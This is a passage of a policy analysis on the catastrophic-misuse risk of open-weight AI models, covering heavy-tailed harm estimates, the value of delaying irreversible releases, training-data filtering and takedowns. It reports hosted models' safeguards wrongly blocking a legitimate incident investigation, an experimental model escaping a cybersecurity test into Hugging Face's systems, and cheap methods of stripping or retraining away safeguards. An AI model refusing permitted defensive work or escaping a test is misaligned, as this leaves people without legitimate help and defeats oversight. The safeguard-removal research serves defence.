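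In *Estimating the Historical and Future Probabilities of Large Terrorist Events* (2013), Aaron Clauset and Ryan Woodard used a database of 13,274 deadly attacks worldwide between 1968 and 2007 to ask how surprising the attacks of 11 September 2001 were, given the rest of the data. Those attacks killed nearly 3,000 people, almost six times as many as the next largest event. Clauset and Woodard fitted several mathematical curves to the larger attacks and refitted them to many random resamples of the data. Depending on the curve, the chance of at least one attack that large in the period was between 11% and 35%, which makes it unusual but not extremely improbable.

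One of their curves was a Pareto law, or power law. Above some minimum size *m*, the chance that an attack kills more than *x* people is

*P(more than x) = (m / x)^a*

where *a* is the tail exponent, and a smaller *a* means a heavier tail. The fit gave *a* of about 1.4 for attacks with at least ten deaths. (Papers often report the exponent of the density curve, which is larger by one, so the same result appears as 2.4.) An attack of this kind then has about a 1 in 2,600 chance of killing 2,750 people, roughly the toll in New York. The data contain about a thousand such attacks, which makes the chance of at least one about 32%.

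If we repeat the calculation with a thin-tailed curve, an exponential with the same minimum and the same average of 35 deaths, the chance that an attack kills 2,750 people falls to less than 1 in 10^47. The two curves give very different probabilities for the worst attacks, yet it is hard to tell from data on ordinary attacks which curve is right.

The estimate also depends heavily on the exponent, *a*. Under a Pareto law with *a* above 1, the worst 1% of events cause a fraction 0.01^(1 − 1/a) of all harm. The table compares the fitted exponent with one for a hypothetical heavier tail, using a minimum of ten deaths per event in both cases.

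| | Exponent 1.4 | Exponent 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Median attack | 16 deaths | 19 deaths |
| Average attack | 35 deaths | 110 deaths |
| Share of deaths from the worst 1% of attacks | 27% | 66% |
| Share of deaths from attacks that kill more than 10,000 | 6% | 50% |

Typical attacks look almost the same in these two worlds, but the average harm in one is three times that in the other. With an exponent of 1.1, half of the expected deaths come from attacks larger than any in the database. The average of past attacks would then usually be far below the true average, because the attacks that account for much of the true average have not happened yet.

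We can use this to compare the two estimates of biological risk. Williams and colleagues' experts thought AI could add 1.2 percentage points to the yearly chance of an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. If every such epidemic killed exactly 100,000 people, that would be 1,200 expected deaths a year. If death tolls instead follow a Pareto distribution starting at 100,000, an exponent of 1.4 gives 4,200 expected deaths a year and an exponent of 1.1 gives 13,200, which is close to Righetti's 12,000. Nobody could tell these two exponents apart from existing data, but the choice between them changes the estimate more than most disagreements about probability do.

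Exponents from bombings and shootings may not apply to epidemics. Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb studied historical epidemics in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020) and found a tail so heavy that the average number of victims would be infinite if the size of the human population didn't limit it. But their data come from natural epidemics, and an attacker's germ might spread much less well than one shaped by years of evolution.

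### Putting the inputs together

In the earlier example, each of a hundred motivated people has a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of causing a severe event. That could be a 1% chance a year of making an attempt and a 1% chance that the attempt succeeds. If a successful attempt kills 100,000 people, the expected harm from the whole group is 1,000 deaths a year. Nobody knows any of these inputs to within a factor of two, so the table gives each a 90% range from one-tenth of its middle value to ten times that value.

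| Input | Middle value | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Motivated people with access | 100 | 10 to 1,000 |
| Chance that one of them makes an attempt in a year | 1% | 0.1% to 10% |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 1% | 0.1% to 10% |
| Deaths from a success | 100,000 | 10,000 to 1,000,000 |
| **Expected deaths per year** | **1,000** | **10 to 100,000** |

Multiplying all the lowest values would give a tenth of a death a year, and multiplying all the highest would give ten successful attacks and ten million deaths a year. Both results are far too extreme. If the errors are independent, some will be high while others are low, and they partly cancel. If the uncertainty in each input follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, four inputs each uncertain by a factor of ten give a product uncertain by a factor of a hundred.

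That is still an enormous range. Averaged over all of it, the expected harm is about 50,000 deaths a year, fifty times the middle estimate, because the high values are much further above the middle than the low values are below it. A careful assessor would lower this average by excluding combinations that history contradicts, such as several catastrophes a year. But two people who agreed on everything in the table could still report numbers fifty times apart if one gave the median and the other the mean, so an estimate has limited value unless it specifies which it is.

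This uncertainty affects how many lives a takedown saves, but not the percentage by which it reduces the harm. That percentage depends only on who keeps access. If the takedown removes 5% of the harm, it prevents between half a death and 5,000 deaths a year.

### What a quiet record proves

A few years without a catastrophe from open-weight models, which defenders of open release sometimes point to, can rule out only high yearly probabilities. If the yearly probability of a catastrophe is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* years is (1 − p)^n. At 95% confidence, the record is compatible with any *p* for which this chance is at least 5%. Three years without a catastrophe are therefore compatible with any yearly probability up to 63%, and thirty years with any up to about 9.5%. Ruling out a yearly probability above 1% would take almost 300 years without a catastrophe.

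The relevant record is also shorter than it looks, because years in which open-weight models could barely write a coherent protocol are not evidence about the models of 2026. If only the past year counts, a year without a severe event is compatible with any annual probability up to 95%.

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) says that we should not mistake the absence of catastrophic misuse for evidence of safety. It is evidence, but very weak evidence. Someone who thinks the true yearly probability of a catastrophe is equally likely to be 0.3% or 1.5%, the experts' figures without and with capable models, should lower the chance of the higher figure from 50% to 49% after three years without a catastrophe, and to 41% after thirty. A few uneventful years are strong evidence against a claim that a catastrophe is 90% likely each year, but the serious estimates are far lower.

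Failed attempts are more frequent than catastrophes, so we can learn from them sooner. Bleek argues that they may warn of more successful attacks to come. Aum's biological attacks of 1990 and 1993 harmed nobody, but by 1995 the same people were releasing sarin. A count of serious catastrophes in Japan would have stayed at zero for those five years, even though the police had complaints from neighbours and samples from the roof of Aum's building. Governments might get similar warnings about AI if they recorded suspicious equipment orders, interrupted plots and attempts to buy pathogens, and noted whether the people involved had used a model. These records would help estimate how many people try and where they get stuck, but not how much harm a successful attack would do.

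### Numbers that may not deserve the name

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject much of this kind of reasoning in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They argue that a trustworthy probability needs either a set of similar past events, as insurers have for house fires, or a well-tested theory, as astronomers have for asteroids. They say we have neither for human extinction caused by AI, so the forecasts are personal judgements that look more precise than they are.

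It is hard to check which forecasters are good at estimating the chances of rare events. If one person gives an event a 1% chance and another gives it 0.01%, and it does not happen, both receive almost perfect scores, although one may have overstated the risk a hundredfold. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median specialist estimated a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median generalist forecaster estimated 0.38%. Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap.

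The risk of a biological attack is somewhat easier to estimate than the risk of extinction, because there have been a few attempts and researchers can test some of the steps, as the Cambridge trial did. But where tests have been possible, the forecasters have done badly. They overestimated how many novices would succeed in the laboratory, and they expected a model to match the virologists about five years later than one did. Because these errors are in opposite directions, we cannot correct the forecasts simply by adjusting them up or down.

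Narayanan and Kapoor therefore seem right that nobody should base a rule on the difference between 1.0% and 1.5%. But a regulator still has to judge the probability, because allowing a release when the danger is unproven means treating the danger as small, and blocking it means treating the danger as large. Writing the estimate down at least lets other people dispute it. The objection is a good reason to prefer decisions that would be sound across a wide range of probabilities over ones that depend on a particular figure.

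### Whether tiny probabilities can justify anything

Another worry is that expected harm gives too much power to whoever can imagine the worst disaster, because a large enough loss can make any precaution seem worthwhile, however unlikely the loss is. The economist Martin Weitzman formalized this problem in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). He assumed that we are unsure how bad a catastrophe could be, that our uncertainty has a heavy tail, and that each further loss hurts more as people get poorer, without limit as their consumption approaches zero. Under these assumptions, the expected benefit of setting aside a little more for the future is infinite, so society should give up almost everything it has to reduce the risk slightly. Weitzman called this result a "dismal theorem".

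William Nordhaus, another climate economist, answered in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the theorem holds only under special conditions. The tail has to be heavy enough compared with people's aversion to risk, and the harm from losing everything has to be infinite. He thought the second condition implausible because it means society would pay any price to remove even a tiny chance of ruin, which people do not do for asteroids or anything else. He accepted Weitzman's point that the choice of probability distribution can decide the result.

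If we measure harm in deaths among people now alive, the expected harm is finite. The loss cannot exceed about 8 billion lives, so a one-in-a-billion yearly chance of killing everyone has an expected harm of about eight deaths a year, which justifies some effort but not unlimited effort. Philosophers who also count the people who would never be born get a much larger number, so the problem is harder for them to resolve. The estimated probabilities of biological attacks are not this small, though. A 1% yearly chance is similar to risks that insurers and flood engineers deal with routinely.

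Even with a limit on the loss, someone can invent a remote scenario and give it a made-up probability of one in a million. A reasonable defence is to include a scenario in the calculation only if its proponents describe the sequence of steps and offer some evidence for each. A small group using a model to help start an epidemic passes that test, although several of the steps remain in doubt.

Climate policy also has an advantage over releasing model weights, which nobody can recall once they are public. A government that finds the climate more sensitive to greenhouse gases than it expected can cut emissions faster, which limits how severe the worst outcomes can become.

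### The harms that are already happening

Adam Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, has a more practical objection to the focus on catastrophe. Writing in CTC Sentinel (2026), he argues that a few funders interested in extreme risks dominate AI safety funding, while criminals and extremists already use AI for fraud, radicalisation and child sexual exploitation. Risk managers usually struggle to get anyone to take rare disasters seriously, and he thinks AI safety has the opposite problem. He writes that time spent on a hypothetical disaster is time taken from addressing harm that is "already killing people". His organisation has recorded more than 30 real plots or attacks, linked to more than 70 deaths, in which people used AI as an operational assistant.

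The 70 deaths linked to AI are a count of real victims, though some or all of them might have died anyway. Righetti's estimate of 12,000 deaths a year comes from a model that relies on several guesses, so comparing the two figures doesn't show that the second is 170 times more important. The estimate still deserves some weight, even though its victims can't yet be identified. If it were a hundred times too high, the corrected figure would still be 120 deaths a year.

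Hadley's complaint about how funders divide their money is fairly persuasive, but it is a weaker argument for ignoring tail risk when deciding about a particular open-weight model. Hadley himself considers the ease of removing a model's safeguards the main strategic problem, and warns that releasing such models could be "catastrophically irreversible". The same test of what a model will explain once its safeguards are removed can inform work on both ordinary terrorism and mass-casualty attacks.

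The two concerns conflict more sharply when a platform has to choose which models to remove first. One model may generate thousands of scams, while another has almost no known misuse but is unusually good at virology. The platform will never reach the second model if it ranks by reported incidents, but it may leave the scams running if it ranks by imagined catastrophes. It needs a rough way to compare the two kinds of harm.

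### Working backwards from the cost

When nobody trusts the estimates, we can ask how likely the disaster would have to be for a measure to be worth its cost. This is the break-even probability. For a measure that costs *C* a year and removes a fraction *r* of the risk of an event with loss *L*, it is

*break-even yearly probability = C / (r × L)*

John Mueller and Mark Stewart applied this kind of reasoning to American counter-terrorism in *Terror, Security, and Money* (2011). They calculated that the increase in spending since 2001 would pay for itself only if it prevented more than four attacks a day the size of the one attempted in Times Square in 2010. Even without a forecast of terrorism, readers could suspect that the spending did not prevent that many.

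Suppose a takedown costs $100 million a year, mostly in lost benefits to legitimate users, and guards against an event that would kill 100,000 people. At $10 million per death, roughly what American agencies use to value safety rules, the loss from the event is $1 trillion. The relevant probability is the yearly risk that the model adds, since a takedown cannot remove the rest.

| Motivated users who keep access | Share of added risk removed | Break-even added risk per year |
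|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 0.2%, or 1 in 500 |
| 40% | 60% | 0.017%, or 1 in 6,000 |

Williams and colleagues' experts estimate that AI adds 1.2 percentage points a year to the risk, and Righetti's figure is 0.85. If a single model were responsible for all of the added risk, the takedown would be worthwhile in both rows. A sceptic who thinks these figures are ten times too high would put the added risk at about 0.1 percentage points a year. The takedown would then fail the test if 95% of motivated users kept access, but pass it easily if only 40% did. In the 40% case, the sceptic and the experts would agree about the takedown even though they disagree about the probability. In the 95% case they would still disagree, and it would make sense to spend the next month finding out how many motivated users can still get the model, since that is easier to study than the chance of an epidemic.

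## Deciding on a release that cannot be reversed

A developer who spends a month studying a model before publishing its weights loses some time but can still decide either way. Publishing the weights gives up that choice permanently. If a regulator then studies the model for a month before ordering a takedown, it accepts another month of downloads. Economists worked out how to calculate the value of keeping such a choice open in the 1970s, when they asked whether governments should allow building on wilderness.

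### What it is worth to wait

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) compares preserving a piece of land with developing it. A government can develop preserved land later, but it cannot get the wilderness back after developing it. If the government expects to learn more about what the wilderness is worth, preserving it has extra value because the government can still act on what it learns. Claude Henry's *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* (1974) describes the same "irreversibility effect". The effect applies even to someone who has no dislike of risk and only wants the best result on average.

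Suppose a model brings 10 units of benefit in each of two periods but has a 5% chance of being dangerous. If it is dangerous, it also causes 150 units of harm in every period people can use it. The expected harm is 7.5 units a period, which leaves an average gain of 2.5 units a period.

A developer that publishes at once gets this gain twice, for a total of 5 units. A developer that waits gets nothing in the first period. If it learns during that period whether the model is safe, it publishes only in the 95% of cases where it is, which is worth 9.5 units on average. Hosting the model in the first period, and continuing only if it proves safe, is worth 12 units.

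| Choice | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights now | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Wait, learn the truth, publish only if safe | 0 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Host now, continue only if safe | 2.5 | 9.5 | 12 |
| Wait, learn nothing, publish | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

If the developer would learn nothing by waiting, it should publish at once, since waiting would only waste a period. The information is worth 7 units (9.5 minus 2.5) because it lets the developer avoid a net loss of 140 units (150 of harm less 10 of benefit) in the 5% of cases in which the model is dangerous.

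Real tests miss some dangerous models. If a test catches a share *d* of them and never raises a false alarm, waiting is worth 2.5 + 7*d*, so waiting is better than publishing at once when the test catches more than about 36% of dangerous models. If the model would stay in use for ten periods instead of two, a test that catches 4% would justify waiting for one period, because a mistake would do harm for much longer.

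The figure for hosting is generous, because some people cannot use a hosted model or get less from it. If hosting brought only 6 units of benefit in the first period, hosting first and publishing once the model had proved safe would be worth 8, which is less than waiting but more than publishing at once. But a provider that monitors its users would probably prevent some of the harm.

The example also treats publication as completely irreversible, although a takedown may partly reverse it. Suppose the developer publishes now and takes the model down if it turns out to be dangerous. The takedown ends all of the benefits. If it also removes 60% of the harm, this plan is worth 9 units, nearly as much as waiting. If it removes only 5%, the lost benefits outweigh the harm prevented, so the developer would do better to leave the model up, and publishing is again worth 5 units. Publishing instead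 of waiting therefore gives up more value when more of the motivated users keep their access after a takedown.

### Learning something in the meantime

Six months of hosting the model will probably reveal typical misuse, but a trial period without incidents reveals little about tail risk, so for that purpose it is close to the "learn nothing" row of the table. Someone has to test for tail risk to learn about it before the weights are released.

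The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* names full-access audits and curating the training data as the two most important measures for such models. In a full-access audit, the auditors get the model's weights and can retrain it to be as harmful as possible, as OpenAI's researchers did with gpt-oss. Without such an audit, delaying a release out of caution may achieve very little.

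### A fixed model in a changing world

What people can do with a published model changes over time, even if its weights stay the same. Toh and Jain point out that others can compress the model to run on cheaper machines, merge it with other models, or build it into an agent with access to tools. They rank autonomy on five levels, from a system that only answers prompts to one that can acquire resources or start further agents. A developer might test a model at the lowest level, and two years later someone else might publish software that moves it up three levels without changing the weights.

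Cheaper hardware also lets more people run a model. At about $25,000 a chip, the 35 chips that would hold Kimi K3 cost $875,000. If that price halved every two years, they would cost about $109,000 after six years. Rental prices would presumably fall too.

Removing safeguards is already cheap. Toh and Jain cite researchers who undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing. Özcan and colleagues describe research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safeguards while fine-tuning it for something else, and standard tests often failed to detect the change.

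The danger can also fall as defences outside the model improve, and a newer model may make an old one pointless to misuse. The UK AI Security Institute suggests that a developer who withdraws a harmful model could speed this up by offering a safer replacement. That should work well for ordinary users, who want the better product, but less well for someone who wants the old model because it will do things the safer one won't.

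A release test has to judge what a model could do over several years, using only the tools available when the test is run. Testers can allow for this by using the best agent software available and leaving a margin for later improvements. A developer can also repeat the tests as tools improve, while it still hosts the model and a bad result can change its decision.

### If someone else will publish anyway

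Özcan and colleagues observe that one company can freely publish the kind of model that another considers too dangerous to release. Open-weight models are only months behind closed ones, so a developer may reasonably suspect that withholding a model will only delay access to its capabilities.

In the example, suppose a rival may publish an equivalent model in the second period, whatever the first developer does. If the rival does, the first developer's choice affects only the first period. Waiting is still better than publishing at once unless the chance of the rival's release is above 64%. Hosting first is better than publishing at once unless the rival's release is certain, because the developer gets the same first-period gain and can still stop.

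There are two reasons to be careful with the argument that someone else will release a similar model anyway. First, each developer that acts on it can make it true for the others. Second, it assumes that rivals will ignore what the first developer finds, but a developer that discovers a serious danger can tell them and the authorities, and some rivals may hold back as a result. Even a delay of months has some value if hospitals and software companies use the time to prepare.

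### One mistaken developer is enough

Even without competition, many developers are harder to restrain than one. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group of people who all want to do good and can each take some action alone. If the action is harmful, it will still happen if just one person overestimates its value enough to go ahead, and a larger group is more likely to contain such a person.

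The chance that at least one developer releases a dangerous model is calculated in the same way as the chance that at least one attacker succeeds. If ten developers each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging the model safe, there is a 65% chance (1 − 0.9^10) that at least one of them publishes it.

Bostrom and colleagues stress that nobody in their model is selfish or biased towards action. Commercial pressure to publish would make the problem worse. Their clearest historical case is Thomas Austin, an Australian landowner who imported a dozen or two European rabbits in 1859 because he thought a few could do little harm. Many other people could have introduced wild rabbits, and only one of them had to think it was a good idea.

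They suggest several remedies. Developers can share their evidence before anyone acts. A developer working alone can require a larger expected benefit before publishing than it otherwise would, because if nobody else has published, the others may know something it doesn't. Or the group can vote, and the losing side can comply even if it still disagrees. If the ten developers published only when at least six were in favour, the chance of wrongly publishing would fall from 65% to about 1 in 6,800.

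That last figure depends on the errors being independent. Developers often rely on the same public tests, and if all their errors came from a shared test, they would be wrong together 10% of the time and voting would not lower that rate. A vote works best among people who have tested the model in different ways.

In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, and the pause held until a conference at Asilomar produced guidelines in February 1975. A similar agreement would be harder to reach for open-weight developers, who are spread across rival companies and countries. Bostrom and colleagues note that national laws can shift the problem to the level of countries, where the one with the most favourable view of a release decides for everyone.

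Bostrom and colleagues also raise the objection to their own proposal that much of what people now regard as progress came from individuals who defied their contemporaries. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, and a vote among officials with access to them would probably have gone against him. Bostrom and colleagues answer that we may remember the successes better than the failures, and that people in the past may have been too deferential for other reasons. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply on an online forum, builds on the objection to argue that acting alone has mostly been beneficial.

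The historical objection is a good reason not to require consensus for every model, but it is weaker when several competent testers have found a model dangerous. Ellsberg's colleagues mostly disagreed with him about policy, whereas the developers in the example disagree about a fact that further testing could settle.

### What people gain from open weights

All of these calculations include a benefit of 10 units, which anyone who wants to restrict a release has to take seriously. Researchers gain because they can look inside a model and change it, which hosted access rarely allows. According to Casper and colleagues, the release of DeepSeek-R1 made independent safety research possible on a model close to the frontier. A hospital or law firm gains because it can run the model on its own machines instead of sending confidential records to another company.

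Open weights also limit how much power a few companies and governments have over everyone else. In June 2026, customers around the world lost access to two Anthropic models within hours because of one American order. A company running its own copy of a model could not have been cut off this way.

Hugging Face found in July 2026 that dependence on hosted models can also hinder defence. OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* describes how an experimental OpenAI model escaped from a cybersecurity test and got into Hugging Face's systems. After containing the intrusion, the security team tried to analyse the logs with leading hosted models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of attack code and malicious commands. The team finished its investigation with GLM-5.2, which it could run without anyone's permission. CBS News names Claude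 Opus and Fable among the models whose safeguards interfered.

This is strong evidence that safeguards on hosted models can fail the people they are meant to protect, and at a bad moment. It is weaker evidence on whether open weights help defenders more than attackers overall, since an attacker can use GLM-5.2 without permission too. The model was also good enough for the job even though it was several months behind the best closed models. The episode therefore supports having some capable open-weight models available, but not necessarily publishing every new model that advances the frontier.

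OpenMined, a non-profit that develops technology for controlled data sharing, suggests that Hugging Face could instead have proved to a provider that the logs came from its own servers and that an authorised team was investigating them. The provider could then have granted a narrow exception. This would help with the next similar incident if providers agreed to it and could check the proof within hours.

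The economic benefits are harder to measure. Özcan and colleagues cite an estimate that open-source software will add about 2.2% to national economies in the long run, but they find few studies of open-weight models. Since an assessor should count only the risk that a release adds, it is fair to count only the added benefits too. Toh and Jain argue that students mostly don't need the most capable systems. If a good open-weight model already exists, another may add little for students, though it may matter a lot to a small company that competes with larger ones.

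### Ways to offer a model

A developer has more choices than publishing everything or nothing.

| Choice | Main advantage | Main weakness | Can the developer still stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | Everyone gets the benefits at once | Any mistake is permanent | No |
| Staged release | Common misuse shows up while the developer can still react | Rare harms probably will not show up | Yes, until the weights are out |
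| Release after filtering the training data | The protection is part of the weights | Users can supply the missing knowledge | No |
| Weights for vetted users | Researchers can study and change the model | One leak makes it public | Only until a leak |
| Hosting, with fewer restrictions for vetted users | Defenders and researchers can do sensitive work | The provider decides whom to trust | Yes |
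| Hosting only, on the same terms for everyone | The provider can monitor, repair and withdraw the model | Users depend on the provider | Yes |

Staged release comes closest to the best row in the option-value example. A developer can begin with a hosted version, watch how people use it, and publish the weights months later if it finds nothing wrong. Moonshot hosted Kimi K3 first, but it announced the release date for the weights in advance and gave outside testers only eleven days, during which the British and American institutes did no biology tests. A hosted stage helps more when the developer waits for the tests to finish before publishing the weights.

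Giving the weights only to vetted users still risks a leak. Meta tried it with LLaMA, and the weights leaked in about a week. If a developer approves 500 people and each has a 0.5% chance of leaking the files, on purpose or through poor security, the chance of at least one leak is 92%. Vetting works much better with hosted access, because the provider can close the account of a user who proves untrustworthy. It could also have helped Hugging Face. Researchers who need to alter the weights could do so on machines the developer controls, though some would object to working under a company's supervision.

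Hosting does best in the example because it keeps every later option open. But the benefits lost by keeping a harmless model closed indefinitely also add up, and no incident ever reveals the loss. A developer that promises to publish a model once it is safe should specify which test results would persuade it.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

An attacker cannot recover knowledge that a model never learned. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how far this holds. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and EleutherAI (a research group that publishes open models), trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights.

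The filter worked in two steps. A simple program searched each document for a list of suspicious terms, such as the names of pathogens, and passed about 91% of documents without further checks. Any document with at least two of the terms went to a small AI classifier, which checked whether the text contained the unwanted biology. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing used to train the models. In the strictest version, the team skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training data.

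The team measured dangerous knowledge with questions about related but harmless biology. Always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46% on the original test, where blind guessing would score 25%, so the team removed questions that a model could answer without reading them. The filtered models did no better than chance on one version of the test, and about as well as the unfiltered model on general knowledge and common sense.

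The team then tried to undo the filtering by fine-tuning the models on the kind of biology text that the filter had removed. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, usually fail within a few hundred steps, each a small adjustment to the weights. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia text, as a user with no harmful intent might do, did not restore the knowledge either, although it soon undid one of the leading alternative safeguards.

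This is the most encouraging result for anyone who wants to publish weights safely, but it has limits. The attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs, so the need for computing power would not stop a determined person. O'Brien and colleagues think good training text may be the real obstacle, since the researchers who made the harmless dataset and its test questions reported spending more than $200,000. A funded group might be able to pay that, though a lone novice could not. Anyone who retrained the model could then publish it for others to use.

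The filtered models also answered well when the prompt included the missing facts, for instance in a passage from a scientific paper. An attacker can supply such passages by connecting the model to a web search. A second safeguard, circuit breaking, scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful topics, and adding it stopped the models from answering well with these passages. But no combination of safeguards worked when the team both retrained the model and gave it the passages. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person with a search tool could also find such passages without the model, which limits how much the model adds.

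The models were small and weak by current standards, and the tests used multiple-choice questions, not laboratory work. Larger models may piece together from harmless text what the filter removed. OpenAI's filtering of gpt-oss had no clear effect, though Casper and colleagues note that developers rarely say how much data they removed, which makes comparison difficult. Their review suggests that filtering works for broad scientific fields but not for narrow topics or for tendencies such as abusive language. Filtering may not work for hacking at all, because someone who learns to defend a program also learns to attack it.

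For biology, filtering seems well worth doing before any open release. It makes misuse harder for the people with the fewest resources, and every copy keeps this protection even after a takedown. A developer should still test the filtered model as an attacker would use it, with a search tool and after retraining.

### The dispute of July 2026

In July 2026, soon after Kimi K3 appeared, the Trump administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese models again. Four days after those reports, on 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others published an open letter against restricting open weights. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) contains the letter and its later signatories. The letter had 25 signatories on the first day, 77 when Anthropic replied on 27 July (according to PPC Land), and more than 270 by 3 August.

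The signatories argue that open weights make advanced AI cheaper, increase competition and free customers from depending on one provider. They accept that the risks are "real and distinct" and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they say defenders need models as good as the attackers', and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They compare open weights with open-source software, which became more secure because many people could inspect it.

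The comparison with open-source software is only partly convincing. When someone finds a flaw in such software, its users want the fix and install it. But people who want a model's help with a biological attack will keep the version that provides it, so researchers who find the danger can only warn others.

The signatories also want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". This is sensible for typical misuse, but for a rare catastrophe it would mean waiting for the event that the protection is supposed to prevent.

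Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that Anthropic was the only leading AI developer that did not sign. In the company's reply, chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and considered those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable open and closed models, tighter controls on selling chips to China, and action against companies that train their models on large amounts of output from competitors' models.

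Amodei's point about businesses follows from the difference between casual and motivated users. A ban on commercial use would take the model away from nearly all of its legitimate users but hardly any of the motivated minority, who don't need a licence or an invoice to use it. By the break-even formula, the ban would lose much of the model's benefit and remove almost none of the severe risk.

He also disputes the claim that broad access favours defenders. Like Hendrycks and colleagues, he expects attackers to have the advantage in biology. He describes this as a worry that tests should settle, and concedes that the tests would need to be global and include China. He thinks China might agree because biological attacks threaten it too.

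Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that critics accuse Anthropic of wanting to protect its closed-model business from competition. In *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, Masnick (2026) argues that the company's conditions would remove what makes open weights useful. He adds that restrictions would lead developers everywhere to build on foreign models, much as they once built the internet on Linux, a free operating system.

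Both sides have commercial interests, so those interests don't settle the matter. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* notes that none of the first signatories sold access to a closed frontier model, and Nvidia sells the chips that others use to run open models. OpenAI and Google sell access to closed frontier models, but they also signed within days.

Mandatory testing could amount to a ban on open-weight frontier models. Fiegerman (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO Says Government Should Be Able to Block New Models* that Amodei wants the government to be able to block models that fail. A hosted model might pass with its filters on, while an equally capable open-weight model might fail because testers rightly assume that users would remove the filters. These different results are fair as long as they reflect a real difference in risk. To establish that,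 testers need to try seriously to break the hosted model's filters and account for the chance that someone steals its weights.

### Sorting models into tiers

Several groups propose rules that become stricter as models become more capable. Özcan and colleagues would let developers publish weights only if they have credible evidence that they can reduce the risks effectively. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to protect the weights of the most advanced systems as they protect other sensitive information.

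Toh and Jain's scheme is the most detailed. Their lowest tier contains models for learning, whose weights anyone may download. A middle tier, for research and business, has conditions such as registration and identity checks, which tighten as capability increases. In the highest tier, vetted organisations use the model through hosting or a similar agreement, without public download of the weights. Regulators assign a tier based on the model's capabilities, autonomy, purpose and safety record, and on how serious mistakes would be in its field. If these factors indicate different tiers, the highest one applies.

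That rule makes sense for tail risk, because one dangerous skill is enough to create it. A model that is strong in virology but mediocre at everything else should not be put in a low tier because of its average. But dangerous skills are the hardest to measure, so laws tend to rely on the computing power used in training instead. According to OpenMined, the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and such a model loses the exemptions that the Act grants to open releases. Developers can easily look up that number, but it is a poor measure of a model's skill in virology.

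Rules can also backfire by encouraging irreversible releases. A US executive order of June 2026 created a nominally voluntary review before release, and officials soon used it to delay models from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenMined cites reports that this pressure is leading some developers towards open weights, because nobody can force a model offline once its weights are public.

Some mistakes in assigning a tier are also easier to correct than others. If a regulator puts a safe model in too high a tier, it can move the model down the next year, and users will have lost a year of benefits. If a dangerous model starts in the lowest tier, moving it up later restricts only people who choose to comply. For borderline models, this favours starting with hosted access and setting a date for another review. Without that review, harmless models would stay closed for as long as the rule lasted.

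## Reducing the harm once the weights are out

If testers find that a published model gives real help with a severe attack, the developer can no longer change how it was released. Developers, platforms and governments can still make copies harder to find and run, or make the attack itself harder to carry out. Making the attack harder usually does more to reduce severe harm, but these defences can take years to build.

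### What a takedown is good for

A takedown works best against typical misuse, as the two-group example showed, but only while convenient copies stay off the popular sites. A platform therefore has to keep looking for those copies.

A takedown can also contain a model that few people have copied. Suppose 100 people download a new model each day and each has a 1% chance of re-uploading it. The chance that nobody has re-uploaded it is 37% after one day, 5% after three and less than 0.1% after a week. A platform that receives a serious warning about a new model should therefore suspend downloads first and investigate afterwards. If the warning proves false, users have lost a few days of access, but if the files stay online during a week of investigation, someone will probably re-upload them before it ends.

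Removing modified versions is worthwhile too, though some matter much more than others. Anyone with modest skill can strip a model's refusals again for a few hundred dollars, so deleting one stripped copy mostly inconveniences people who cannot do that themselves. Deleting a version retrained on expensive biological data matters more, because most people who would download it could never have made it. Platforms should look for such versions first. The UK AI Security Institute notes that techniques for tracing a model's ancestry and watermarking its weights can help to identify copies. People can evade these techniques with some effort, but the institute thinks the main obstacle is getting distribution platforms to build them in.

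A takedown may also stop some people who want to cause severe harm but have little skill. Nobody has measured how many of them give up, so a platform can reasonably hope for this effect but should not report it as a result.

A takedown does not reach people who kept a copy or cut off access to skills that another available model also has. A developer deciding whether to publish should not count a later takedown as a safeguard against severe misuse, since it is weakest against the people who pose the most risk of it.

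### How long hardware keeps people out

A person who has the files of a very large model still needs hardware to run them. Kimi K3 needs about 35 data-centre chips at one byte per weight, which rules out a home computer. In his CTC Sentinel article, Hadley calls this "a logistics barrier rather than a safety property". That barrier disappears for everyone if somebody with enough chips strips the model's safeguards and offers it as a service from a country that doesn't object.

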